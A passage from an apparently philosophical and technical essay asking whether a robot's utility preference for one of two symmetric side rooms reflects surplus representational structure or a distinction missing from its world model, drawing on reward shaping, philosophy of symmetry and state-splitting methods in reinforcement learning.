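So far, the test for asymmetry has been whether uP equals u. This may seem too strict, because different utility functions can represent the same preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. A symmetry might then change only the scale and zero point of u, so that uP = au + b with a > 0.

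In a finite model this can happen only if a = 1 and b = 0. Every permutation of finitely many states has a finite order k, meaning that applying it k times returns every state to its place. If all states have the same utility, u is invariant. Otherwise, let d be the difference between two unequal utilities. Each application of P multiplies this difference by a, so after k applications it is aᵏd. Every state is then back in its place, so aᵏd = d, and since a is positive, a = 1. Each application therefore only adds b, and after k applications u + kb must equal u, so b = 0.

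The same conclusion follows from the ranking of states alone. If P mapped some state to a better one and preserved all comparisons, then applying P again would give a still better one. After k applications we would be back at the original state, which would have to be better than itself.

The robot therefore really does prefer room a. Given a choice between certainly being in a and certainly being in b, it would take a. The preference is idle only because this choice never arises in the robot's model.

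The proof for finite models doesn't apply to transformations of infinite order, which never bring everything back to where it started, however often we repeat them. Tyson's *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility* defines a symmetry of preferences as a transformation of bundles of goods that leaves every comparison between them unchanged. One of its examples is the utility function 2(x₁ + x₂) + sin(x₁ − x₂). Increasing both quantities by π adds 4π to the utility of every bundle, so the ranking stays the same although every bundle has become better. In another example, the utility is the length of the vector (x₁, x₂), with both quantities positive. Swapping the quantities and doubling them doubles every utility, so the ranking again stays the same.

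Exponential discounting is an exception of this kind. An agent that values a future at r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1, cares less about later rewards. If we delay every reward by one step and make the first reward 0, the value U becomes γU. Here a = γ and b = 0, so the delay doesn't change the agent's preferences between futures.

For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.2 one step from now is worth 1.08, more than a reward of 1 now. Delaying both by ten steps shrinks their values to about 0.38 and 0.35, but the agent still prefers the later reward, so only the values violate the symmetry. An agent that instead divides a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay, chooses the earlier reward before the ten steps are added (1 against 0.6) and the later one after (0.091 against 0.1), so its preferences violate the symmetry too.

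### Reward shaping as a false alarm

Rewards in reinforcement learning can also look asymmetric when the ranking of policies is not. The usual cause is potential-based shaping, a way of adding hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called the potential, for every state and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole history, the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it loses on the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that the agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

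Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1/2 for each step that ends in a side room, whichever room it is. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose a designer adds a potential that is 1 in room a and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Symmetric reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Hall to b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay in a | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Stay in b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a to hall | 0 | −1 | −1 |
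| b to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward gives the robot no reason to prefer room a, even if it can see which room it is in, though the last column might suggest that someone wanted it there. If the robot starts in a, shaping lowers its total discounted reward by exactly 1 whatever it does. It loses the 1 at once if it leaves, and if it stays forever, it loses 0.1 a step, which also comes to 1 after discounting. The original utility function u does give the robot a reason to prefer a if it can see which room it is in.

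The terms cancel this way only if the task never ends or the potential is zero wherever it ends. If the task stopped after three steps with the robot in room a, the robot would keep an extra 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and the asymmetry could change its choices.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a general test for whether adding a term to a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking stays the same exactly when, with that term as the only reward, all the actions available in each reachable state are equally good. If we apply this test to the asymmetric part of each reward, the shaped reward passes. The original u fails because, with v as the only reward, a robot that sees it is in room a does better by staying than by leaving.

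Another asymmetry that doesn't change the robot's choices is a bonus of 1 for entering room a and nothing for entering b. The robot can't influence which room it enters, so the bonus is equivalent to 1/2 for entering either. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. S′-redistribution is less safe than shaping because it depends on the transition probabilities. If the robot later gained control over which room it entered, the bonus would start to affect its choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards related in this way can come to differ by any amount wherever the transition probabilities change.

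There are no other false alarms in this setting. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The finite-order argument rules out the multiplication. In larger problems, we can use the canonical forms in *STARC* (2023), which are the same for two rewards exactly when the rewards differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. The map to the canonical form is linear, so we only need to check whether it sends the asymmetric part to zero.

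Reward shaping is a particular problem for methods that infer symmetries from rewards. *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* recommends shaping because it makes rewards more distinctive and prevents the method from treating different states as alike. That helps a learner, but anyone judging a goal should remove the shaping first. Otherwise, two states may look different only because of a shaping reward that has no effect on the best policy.

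### Models that are only nearly symmetric

A model learned from data rarely has an exact symmetry. If the robot's model gave the two side rooms probabilities of 0.503 and 0.497, it would fail the strict test for symmetry. A sensible procedure is to look for permutations that nearly preserve the model, check whether the data support the remaining differences, and then work out how much those differences could affect the agent's choices.

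For large models, one can learn the candidate permutations. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) learns approximate symmetries, each a transformation of the state's features paired with a relabelling of the actions. To look for strict symmetries, we would keep the action labels fixed. We would also have to leave out the rewards, because the method pushes value estimates to be nearly equal within each orbit, which would hide the asymmetry we want to measure.

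Next, we average the learned transition and observation probabilities over the candidate symmetries and check whether the averaged model predicts new data as well as the original. It always will for the two rooms, because no observation depends on how the probability is split between them, so the 0.503 is an accident of training. In other cases, whether it does depends on the amount of data, because averaging improves an estimate only if it removes more noise than real difference. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) shows this for covariance estimates.

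We should compare the probabilities of outcomes given a state and an action, not how often each transition occurs in the records. As *MIRROR* notes, the symmetry of recorded transitions also depends on how they were collected. If an operator drove a robot mostly through the left half of a symmetric building, the records will be lopsided.

A model may also be symmetric in some places and not in others. To find where the symmetry fails, Chang and colleagues train two predictors of what happens next, one of which must respect the symmetry. They then flag the states and actions where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount. To judge a utility function, we would apply this method to the transitions alone.

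Chang and colleagues also bound the effect of the remaining differences for an agent that sees the state. Let ε be the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the original and the averaged transition probabilities. If both models use the same reward and its absolute value never exceeds 1, their optimal values differ by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

Because the denominator is squared, small departures can matter a lot to a patient agent. Suppose that in the robot's learned model, staying in room a has a 1% chance of leading to b, while b never leads to a. Averaging gives a 0.5% chance in each direction, so ε = 0.005. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 when the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 when the highest possible value is 100, which is too loose to be useful.

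In this example, a robot that entered a side room with a symmetric belief and stayed for 100 steps would assign only 18% probability to being in room a. Under u, a patient robot should then go out to the hall and come back in, while under ū it should stay. The robot using u would be acting on a drift that no data could confirm or refute.

Small differences in what the robot sees also add up. If a dark image appears 55% of the time in room a and 45% of the time in room b, the robot learns almost nothing from one look. But after about 150 independent looks, it can typically be 95% sure which room it is in. So how long the robot will be there determines whether we can treat the rooms as exchangeable. The symmetric model is a reasonable approximation for a task that lasts ten steps. Over a thousand steps, the robot will learn which room it is in, and its preference for room a will affect what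 it does.

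## First explanation: the utility depends on surplus structure

The simplest explanation of the robot's preference for room a is that its utility function depends on how the states are listed, not on the building. A list of states has to put one side room in row 2 and the other in row 3, and a utility function can reward row 2 even if the order of the rows means nothing. The utility then depends on surplus structure, a difference that exists only in the representation.

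### A hidden quantity

Ismael and van Fraassen describe an easy way to give any theory surplus structure, which is to add a quantity Q that no law connects to anything observable or measurable. Permuting only the values of Q preserves the laws and the appearances, so the enlarged theory has many worlds that differ only in Q.

An agent can have a goal that depends on Q. In a constructed example, a robot can move between a hall and a single side room, and its model contains a Q that is either always 0 or always 1. If the robot's utility is Q, it has no reason to do anything, because no action affects Q. Suppose instead that the utility is 1 when the robot is in the side room and Q is 1, or when it is in the hall and Q is 0, and is otherwise 0. A robot that gives Q = 1 a probability of 0.6 will stay in the side room and expect a utility of 0.6 per step. A robot that gives it a probability of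 0.4 will stay in the hall. The two robots have the same utility function and expect the same observations, but they act in opposite ways because their prior probabilities for Q differ, and no experience could support or correct either prior.

### Morce and gorce

Ismael and van Fraassen take another example from the philosopher Clark Glymour, who replaced Newtonian force with the sum of two quantities, "morce" and "gorce". Only the sum affects how bodies move, so we can add to one and take the same amount from the other without changing anything else. A force of 10 units could be 7 of morce and 3 of gorce, or 100 and −90.

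Suppose an agent wants the morce on some body to be as large as possible. It prefers a force of 10 that is 7 parts morce to a force of 4 that is 2 parts morce. Now we move 6 units from morce to gorce in the first situation only, which leaves 1 unit of morce there. The agent's preference reverses, although the body moves exactly as before in both situations. (If we moved the same amount in every situation, all utilities would fall by the same constant and the ranking would survive. But no law of the theory ties the division of force in one situation to the division in another.)

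This agent's behavior depends on how it assumes force is divided into morce and gorce. If it assumes that half of every force is morce, it will push the body as hard as it can. If it assumes that morce is always 5 and that gorce makes up the rest, it won't bother to push.

We can delete Q without losing anything, but we can't delete both morce and gorce, because something has to move the bodies. The surplus lies in the division of force between them. We can remove the division by setting either gorce or morce to zero everywhere, and both choices give us Newton's theory with force renamed. The agent's goal becomes a desire for more force if we set gorce to zero, and complete indifference if we set morce to zero. So even when we know that a utility function depends on surplus structure, we may not know what the goal should become.

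### Stating a goal without names

We can test for surplus structure by trying to state the goal in the model's own vocabulary. This vocabulary lets us say that an action leads from one state to another with a certain probability, that the robot sees something in a state with a certain probability, and that two states are the same or different. We can also use "not", "and", "some" and "every", but we can't name any state. A description in this vocabulary that fits one state also fits every other state in its orbit.

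The proof applies an automorphism P to all the states that a statement is about and shows that this does not change whether the statement is true.

1. **Basic statements.** P preserves all transition and observation probabilities, and it never sends two different states to the same one. So the basic statements keep their truth values.
2. **"Not" and "and".** The truth of "not F" and of "F and G" depends only on the truth of F and G, so these keep their truth values too.
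3. **"Some" and "every".** If some state t stands in a given relation to s, then Pt stands in that relation to Ps. The inverse of P gives the converse. "Every state is F" means that no state fails to be F, so it needs no separate argument.

Every longer statement consists of these parts. If someone could describe, without names, the states in which the robot's utility is 1, the description would fit room a and therefore also room b, but the utility of b is 0. So nobody can write down this utility function without a bare label such as "a" or "row 2".

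For finite models the converse also holds. We can write out the whole model with variables in place of names ("there are exactly three different states x, y and z, such that ...") and add that the state in question is y. This description fits the states in one orbit and no others. We can therefore state a utility function without names exactly when it is invariant.

Failing this test doesn't mean that exchangeable states are really one state. Ismael and van Fraassen illustrate the point with Klein's four-group, which consists of an identity element and three others. Each of the three is its own inverse, and the product of any two is the third. No description singles out one of the three, but merging them would leave a group with only two elements. Similarly, we can't state the goal "be in room a" without a name, but we can state "have visited both side rooms", which would make no sense if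 we merged the rooms.

We can also think of the utility function as something added to the model, like an extra column in the table of states. Belot (2003), in *Notes on symmetries*, describes a form of argument against such additions. Someone extends a structure with a new relation to solve a problem, and the relation turns out to break the structure's symmetries. This gives us reason to reject the extension only to the extent that we are confident the original symmetries are the right ones. Belot finds an early instance in Plato's *Timaeus*. Plato's cosmos is a sphere with the Earth at its centre, so there is no more reason to call one direction "down" than any other. Belot notes that this argument works only if we ignore smaller asymmetries, since otherwise we could define "up" as the direction of the Pole Star. The case against the robot's preference likewise depends on how far we trust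 a model in which the rooms are exchangeable.

### Goals written as descriptions

A designer who had to describe the valued room would notice the problem at once. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes writing goals in roughly this way. He wants to base utility on the agent's model of its environment, so that the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own observations. If the agent has to learn the model, the model's states don't exist yet when the designer writes the goal, so the designer writes a specification that the agent later matches to something in the learned model.

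In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three variables, each either true or false, and the agent can observe two of them. The goal refers to the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. Once the agent has learned the model, this description fits exactly one variable, whatever the agent calls it.

Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match no variable or several. In the two-room example, a designer who specified "the side room" would find two matches. Hibbard expects the designers of real agents to know enough about the environment to write specifications that work, and he allows them to include pictures, names and addresses. These would help here only if the model contained something they could match. As long as the rooms are exactly exchangeable in the model, any description in its vocabulary, however long, will fit both or neither. This difficulty is easy to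 miss when the utilities are written as a vector, because the designer can type a 1 into row 2 without saying what distinguishes that row.

### Whether the difference could ever show

A goal can pass the definability test and still depend on a difference that can never be observed. When "move" led to room a with probability 0.7 and to room b with probability 0.3, a designer could describe room a as the side room the robot was more likely to enter, but the robot still couldn't tell when it was in room a. We therefore also need to ask, as with the empty bucket, whether the difference could be observed in any circumstance the model allows.

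Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, explains how a symmetry can make a quantity undetectable. His example is absolute velocity, the speed and direction of a body's motion through space itself. Suppose that Newton's laws are true and complete, and that someone has built a device that displays "at rest" when it examines a body at absolute rest. Imagine a world just like this one, except that everything in it, including the device, moves 5 mph faster towards the north. Newton's laws still hold there, and all bodies have the same positions relative to one another at every moment. The screen must therefore still display "at rest", although the body is now moving. So neither this device nor any other can detect absolute velocity.

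Swapping the rooms is the robot's analogue of speeding up the world. As shown above, whatever the robot does, it expects the same observations from two exchangeable states, so an exact automorphism guarantees that the difference is undetectable within the model. Dasgupta also requires a symmetry to preserve how things look, because the argument would fail if the transformed world looked different.

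The two tests can give different results:

| Goal | Statable without names? | Would any observation reveal success? |
|---|---|---|
| Be in a side room | yes | yes |
| Be in room a | no | no |
| Be in the side room that "move" reaches with probability 0.7 | yes | no |
| Have visited both side rooms | yes | no |

The last goal shows why not every undetectable difference should be treated as meaningless. If a robot is equally likely to enter either side room each time, the probability that it misses one of them in ten entries is only 1/512. It can pursue the goal sensibly and be almost sure of success, although it will never see evidence that there are two rooms. A model with one side room would predict its observations just as well, but a designer with a floor plan may know that there are two and want the robot to clean both.

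Dasgupta argues from the assumption that the laws are complete. An agent's model seldom describes its surroundings completely, so someone else may be able to see what the robot, according to its model, cannot detect.

### Whether symmetry is enough to infer surplus

Suppose that the model is complete and the difference fails both tests. Philosophers of physics still disagree about what follows.

Ismael and van Fraassen hold that if a symmetry preserves both the laws and everything perceptible, we should always treat it as trivial, meaning that it permutes only insignificant features of the representation. On this view, the robot's preference for room a doesn't correspond to anything in the world, and we can discard it as soon as we have found the symmetry. They admit that removing surplus structure from a theory can be harder than finding it. In the Yang–Mills theories of particle physics,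 some quantities show all the formal signs of being surplus, but simply deleting them makes the theory non-local, so it can no longer explain certain effects by what is present where those effects occur.

Dasgupta reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He rejects the common view that we can dispense with such features because they make no difference to anything. If absolute velocity exists, a body's absolute velocity now helps to explain its absolute velocity later. In the same way, the room the robot is in now determines which room it will be in if it stays. He objects to these features because nobody can detect them, and he thinks we should prefer theories without undetectable structure if they are otherwise about as good. Newton knew that absolute velocity was undetectable, but Dasgupta thinks he was reasonable to believe in it because he had no satisfactory alternative. By this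 standard, the case against the robot's preference is complete only when we have a model without the difference that does equally well. If the robot only has to predict what it will see, the model with a hall and one side room does equally well.

Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, argues that a symmetry by itself only motivates us to look for an account of the world without the difference between the situations that the symmetry relates. Until we have one, we should accept that the theory describes distinct situations, even if nobody could tell them apart. If we just declare them identical, we no longer know what the world is like according to the theory. For example, absolute space helps Newton explain the behavior of water in a rotating bucket, so we can't drop absolute space without replacing it.

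An agent that believes Newton's theory might want to bring a space probe to absolute rest. On Møller-Nielsen's view, this goal is coherent even though the agent could never know whether it had succeeded. The symmetry gives the agent a reason to look for better physics before it gives up the goal. One can find such physics by restating Newton's theory in Galilean spacetime, which has absolute acceleration but no absolute velocity, and so no absolute rest for the agent to want.

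Møller-Nielsen makes an exception for isomorphic descriptions that differ only in which object plays which role. These don't require a new theory, only the view that objects have no identity beyond their places in the pattern of relations. The exception covers the two rooms, since "the robot is in a and b is empty" and "the robot is in b and a is empty" differ in just this way. Different divisions of force into morce and gorce assign different numbers to the same body, so they do require a reformulation, which Newton's own theory provides.

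Baker (2022), in *What Are Symmetries?*, replies that we can be justified in treating descriptions as equivalent before we have the better theory. A mathematician who had never seen modern number theory could still reasonably regard "2 + 2 = 4" and "4/2 + 4/2 = 8/2" as expressing the same fact. But Baker accepts that we should be no more confident of the equivalence than we are that an acceptable theory without the difference exists. If we are 80% confident that such a theory exists, we should be at most 80% confident that a utility function's preference between the two descriptions is empty, and the preference may be worth keeping if acting on it means giving up little else.

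Baker also regards a symmetry as part of what a theory asserts, namely a stipulation that certain descriptions represent the same possibility. If the basic truth is "something is F and something is G", but our language has only names and no word for "something", the best we can do is assert "a is F and b is G" and add that this means the same as "b is F and a is G". A table of states has the same limitation, because it has to list the two rooms separately. If the designer has stipulated that the order of the rows is meaningless, a utility function that favours row 2 contradicts the stipulation. Without the stipulation, the same matrices could describe two rooms that really are different. So on Baker's view, we can't tell from the matrices alone whether the utility function depends on surplus structure.

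Belot's counterexamples support this caution. Physicists often define a symmetry as a transformation that preserves the Lagrangian, a function from which they derive the laws of motion. Baker reports that this definition makes all motions of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring, equivalent. Someone who wanted the weight to swing would then seem to care about a difference that exists only in the mathematical description. The definition also generally excludes changes of absolute velocity, so the desire for absolute rest would not count as depending on surplus structure. The robot's case avoids the first mistake because a symmetry there has to preserve what the robot sees, and a swinging weight looks different from a still one.

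But this remedy makes it less clear what symmetry contributes. Read and Møller-Nielsen worry in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* that if we define symmetries partly by what observers can tell apart, the notion becomes redundant as a guide to what is real. The robot example partly supports this, since the detectability test gave the same answer for rooms with entry probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, where no symmetry existed. Symmetry still gives us the definability result, which concerns what a designer can say, not what a robot can see. A verdict of "surplus" should also stay open to revision, because what counts as observable may change. Fletcher suggests that judgements about observability and symmetry develop together as new experiments and arguments appear.

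### Caring about a particular thing

These positions all concern what exists, but an objection from ethics remains. Some values seem to attach to a particular person or thing rather than to anything that fits its description. A widow who has lost her wedding ring may refuse a perfect copy. Parents wouldn't accept an exact duplicate in exchange for their child. If the tests put such values in the same class as the robot's preference for row 2, we have a good reason to distrust the tests.

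The best reply is that the widow can say which ring she wants without naming it. She wants the one her husband gave her at their wedding, and the copy came from a workshop last week. No automorphism swaps the rings in a model that records these histories. She could also identify a ring by its relation to herself, as "the one I am holding". Ismael and van Fraassen mention a navigator who records an iceberg ten miles to the north-east. The navigator means "ten miles from here" and can record this without knowing where on the globe the ship is.

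We can give the robot an attachment of this kind. Suppose it starts in one of the two side rooms, with probability 1/2 for each, and wants to be in that same room two steps later. This goal doesn't name either room, and swapping the rooms throughout a history doesn't change whether the goal is met, because the swap applies to both the starting room and the final room.

| Plan | Probability of ending in the starting room | Probability of ending in room a |
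|---|---|---|
| Stay twice | 1 | 1/2 |
| Move out and back in | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A robot attached to its starting room will stay there, while a robot that wants to end in room a has no reason to prefer either plan. If a designer assigned a utility of 1 to room a to express an attachment, the utility function doesn't do what the designer intended.

An agent whose utility function respects the symmetry need not treat individuals as replaceable. It can want both of two exchangeable people to survive, or want whoever is in its care today to be alive tomorrow, and neither goal depends on how the people are labelled.

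Someone could still value a thing for being that very thing, apart from its history and its relations to anyone. Philosophers call the supposed property of being a particular individual a haecceity. Ismael and van Fraassen think that appealing to haecceities achieves nothing, because we can imagine permuting them too and end up with the same question. Their argument doesn't rule out the value, since the person who holds it will say that the permuted worlds differ in exactly the respect that matters, and the value isn't contradictory if haecceities exist.

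But it has the same problem as a desire for Q to be 1. Nobody could have acquired it through dealings with the object, because those dealings would be part of the object's history, and nobody could find out whether it had been satisfied. Ordinary attachments aren't like this. If "a" was short for something like "the room where the robot was built", the robot's preference may be sensible, and the fault is in the model, which doesn't represent that fact.

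## Second explanation: the model lacks a distinction

A model can treat two rooms as exchangeable because someone compared them and found them alike, or because nobody compared them. The matrices are the same either way. If someone did compare them, there is probably nothing in the rooms for the robot's preference to refer to. If nobody did, the rooms may differ in a way that the designer knew about but the model leaves out.

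### Two reasons for a symmetric model

The statistician Peter Walley drew this distinction in 1991, calling the first case "evidence of symmetry" and the second "symmetry of evidence". Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, illustrate it with a coin tossed by different people. Each outcome depends on the coin and on the person's technique. Someone who knows nothing about tossing techniques has no reason to treat the first toss differently from the second, but also little reason to think the two are alike. In Epstein and Seo's terms, the tosses are "indistinguishable" to her but not necessarily "identical".

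This affects how she bets. Suppose one bet pays 1 if the first toss lands heads and the second tails, and another pays 1 for tails and then heads. She is indifferent between them. Taking half of each gains her nothing if she is sure that technique makes no difference, but it protects her if techniques may differ, because any pattern of biases that hurts one bet helps the other.

Epstein and Seo model her as having a set of possible probabilities and valuing each bet by its worst case. She might, for example, think the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

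| Her view of the two tosses | Worst case for either bet alone | Worst case for half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Same unknown probability of heads | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Possibly different probabilities | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Someone with a single probability for every outcome can never prefer the split, because its expected payoff is the average of two equal numbers. Epstein and Seo connect this to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If someone's probabilities for an endless series of tosses don't depend on the order of the tosses, she must bet as if one unknown probability of heads governed them all. So someone with symmetric evidence who follows ordinary expected utility theory must act as if she had evidence of symmetry.

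The same problem arises in economics. Epstein and Seo cite Brock and Durlauf's critique of research on why some countries grow faster than others. Researchers usually correct for known differences between countries and then apply one statistical model to all of them, although nobody can list every way countries might differ.

De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, distinguish two kinds of invariance for sets of probability distributions. A set is weakly invariant if a symmetry turns each distribution in it into a member of the set. It is strongly invariant if the symmetry leaves every distribution in it unchanged. If you know nothing about a coin, your set contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1. Exchanging heads and tails changes every probability except 1/2, but the set as a whole stays the same. If you know that the coin and the tossing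 mechanism are symmetric, your set contains only 1/2. You would then exchange a bet on heads for the same bet on tails if you were paid any amount, however small. With the larger set, you are undecided between the bets, so you aren't committed to the exchange.

We can treat world models in the same way. Suppose an inspector has measured both side rooms and found no difference. Every model we take seriously should then have the swap as an automorphism. But if the designer described one room and copied the entries for the other, we should also consider models in which the rooms differ, and include the mirror image of each. That set is symmetric as a whole, although many of its members are not. A refinement has a realistic chance of making sense of the preference for room a only in the second case. A robot that stores a single pair of matrices cannot record which case it is in, so the designer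 should write down where the symmetry came from.

### How much the model has to add

Describing every detail of the building would probably distinguish the rooms, but usually much less detail is needed. The stabiliser of the utility function determines the minimum.

In a constructed example, a robot is in a square room whose corners look alike. We number them 1 to 4, going around the room. The robot has two actions. It can stay where it is, or it can move along a wall and end up at either neighbouring corner with probability 1/2. This model has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the identity) and four reflections. All eight are strict, because neither action refers to a direction. The robot values only corner 1, so u = (1, 0, 0, 0). Only the identity and the reflection that swaps corners 2 and 4 and leaves corners 1 and 3 in place preserve u.

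The eight symmetries turn u into 8/2 = 4 different utility functions, one for each corner. In general, the number of versions is the size of the symmetry group divided by the size of the stabiliser of u. The robot's model can't single out one of the four versions, so we have to add a marker with at least four possible values, and four are enough. For example, if the model includes the position of a lamp that could stand in any of the four corners, the robot can value "the corner with the lamp".

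| Utilities of corners 1 to 4 | Symmetries that preserve them | Values the marker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1 (no marker) |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 8 |

Fewer values never suffice. Suppose we can state the goal in terms of the marker without naming any corner. Then any symmetry that leaves the marker in place also leaves the goal unchanged, so it belongs to the stabiliser of u. The marker's stabiliser is therefore no larger than that of u, and the marker must have at least as many possible values as u has versions.

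Having enough values is necessary but not sufficient. A stripe painted on one wall also has four possible positions. Suppose it is on the wall between corners 1 and 2. A reflection that swaps corner 1 with corner 2, and corner 3 with corner 4, leaves the stripe in place but moves the valued corner. Every symmetry that survives a refinement must belong to the stabiliser of u, and this reflection does not. With the stripe, the robot's utility function could favour the ends of the striped wall over the other corners, but could not favour one end over the other.

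The more detailed the preference, the more information the model is missing. In a building with twenty interchangeable rooms, valuing one room requires a marker with 20 values, or about 4.3 bits. Valuing ten of the rooms equally and the other ten not at all requires a marker with 184,756 values, or about 17.5 bits. Giving every room a different utility requires about 61 bits. If the designer has only a few bits of knowledge about the building, that knowledge can't explain a utility function that ranks all twenty rooms.

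The marker must also affect what the robot can observe. Otherwise it is just another hidden quantity like Q, which no experience could confirm.

### Splitting states where values differ

Since the 1990s, researchers in reinforcement learning have developed methods that add distinctions to a model only where they help predict reward. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, McCallum (1993) represents the agent's situation with a hidden Markov model, in which hidden states produce the observations, as in de Blanc's model. The agent splits a hidden state only when this helps it predict utility, so it builds only as much memory as its task requires. This can be far less than it would need to model everything it perceives.

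McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* describes a later method, U-Tree.

1. **Input.** The agent records a chain of actions, observations and rewards. It sorts these records with a decision tree, whose questions concern current or past observations and past actions. Each leaf of the tree is one of the agent's internal states.
2. **Comparison.** Below each leaf, the agent tries out further questions and compares the future discounted rewards of the records that each answer would separate. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
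3. **Split.** If the difference is statistically significant, the trial branches become part of the tree, and the agent tries out new questions below them.

Suppose a lamp flickers on 10% of steps in one side room and 60% in the other, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in the first room. It spends equal time in both. The probability that it is in the rewarded room is 1/7 (14%) after a flicker and 9/13 (69%) after a step without one. If it then stays where it is, these are also the probabilities that its future reward is above zero. With enough records, the test will detect this difference, and U-Tree will add the question "Did the lamp flicker?" Without the lamp or some other clue, U-Tree would have no question that separates the rooms, however much their rewards differed.

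McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated driving task in which the agent chose where to look and when to change lanes. The task had over 21,000 world states and 2,500 sensor states, and some situations required the agent to remember three steps. Remembering everything for three steps would have required 2,500³, or about 16 billion, internal states. U-Tree used 143 internal states and drove better than a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours.

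Finton (2018), in *When Do Differences Matter?*, argues that some differences in value are irrelevant, such as differences in the value of an action the agent would never choose. His method takes estimates of each action's value and looks one step ahead from each state. Two states can share a representation if the same actions are best or nearly best in both and the states are close in value. Otherwise the agent should separate them.

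Suppose the robot can see which side room it is in, receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in room a, and discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9. In room a, staying is worth 10 and leaving 7.56. In room b, leaving is worth 7.56 and staying 6.81. The rooms have different best actions, and their values, 10 and 7.56, are far apart, so Finton's rule separates them unless we set very loose tolerances. Under the group average, staying is worth 5 in both rooms and is the best action in both, so the rule would let the robot merge them.

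Block splitting instead starts by treating all states as the same. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) adapts it to large problems. The method takes recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, and puts all the states into one block. It first separates states with different expected immediate rewards. It then compares the states' successor features, which here are the expected discounted number of visits to each existing block. If the successor features of two states in a block differ by more than a chosen threshold, the method puts those states in separate blocks. It repeats this step until the blocks stop changing.

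We can apply the procedure to the square room by hand, with a reward of 1 for each step that starts in corner 1.

| Round | Basis for splitting | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 1 | immediate reward | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | expected visits to the existing blocks | {1}, {2, 4}, {3} |
| 3 | expected visits to the existing blocks | no change |

Round 2 separates corner 3 from the others because the robot can't reach corner 1 from there in one step. Corners 2 and 4 stay together, as they do under the stabiliser. A symmetry in the stabiliser preserves both transitions and rewards, so block splitting never separates states that the symmetry exchanges. Block splitting therefore adds no more distinctions than the least sufficient refinement.

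In one of Lehnert and colleagues' experiments, the agent sees images of a lock with three numbered dials and gets a reward when the first two both show 9. The third dial is irrelevant, so the method correctly reduces the 1,000 combinations to 100 states. It also produces a few spurious states, because prediction errors that slightly exceed the threshold look like real differences. Lehnert and colleagues exclude these by ignoring states with very few observations, which make up less than 0.5% of the data. A small split in a learned model may therefore be an artefact of prediction error.

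Smidt and colleagues use symmetric neural networks to look for a missing variable that would break a symmetry. We can see the principle in the square room. If a network respects the eight symmetries and nothing in its input distinguishes the corners, its output must be the same for all four. The closest it can get to u = (1, 0, 0, 0) is 1/4 everywhere, with a total squared error of 3/4. No amount of training reduces this error. We now give the network an additional input z, with one number for each corner, all starting at zero. In the simplest network of this kind, the output for a corner is 1/4 plus its z. The error then falls fastest if we change z in proportion to

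(3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4),

which is the asymmetric part of u. Here the network's output is compared with a target, and a remaining error that no symmetric output can remove is the signal to add a distinction. Adjusting z in this direction doesn't break any symmetry in the stabiliser of u, because these symmetries preserve both the target and the network.

When the target is a measurement, the new input is a clue to something missing from the description of the system, but when the target is a utility function, the input only repeats the asymmetry. We would get exactly the same z if the designer had meant to value all four corners and had mistyped three of the numbers. Block splitting has the same weakness when the rewards come from the utility function instead of from experience. These methods find the distinction that a utility function requires, but we can't use them to determine whether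 that distinction exists in the world.

Wierstra and Wiering, in *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models*, modify the standard training procedure for hidden Markov models so that the model learns to predict both observations and utility. This is closer to what we need, because when a distinction also improves the prediction of observations, the utility function is not the only reason to make it.

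An agent's own habits can keep it from learning a distinction. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the far end. The agent gets a reward only if it reaches the door with the key. If it always fetches the key first, it always has the key when it nears the door, so it can learn to ignore whether it has the key and rely on its location alone. It then fails when someone places it near the door without the key.

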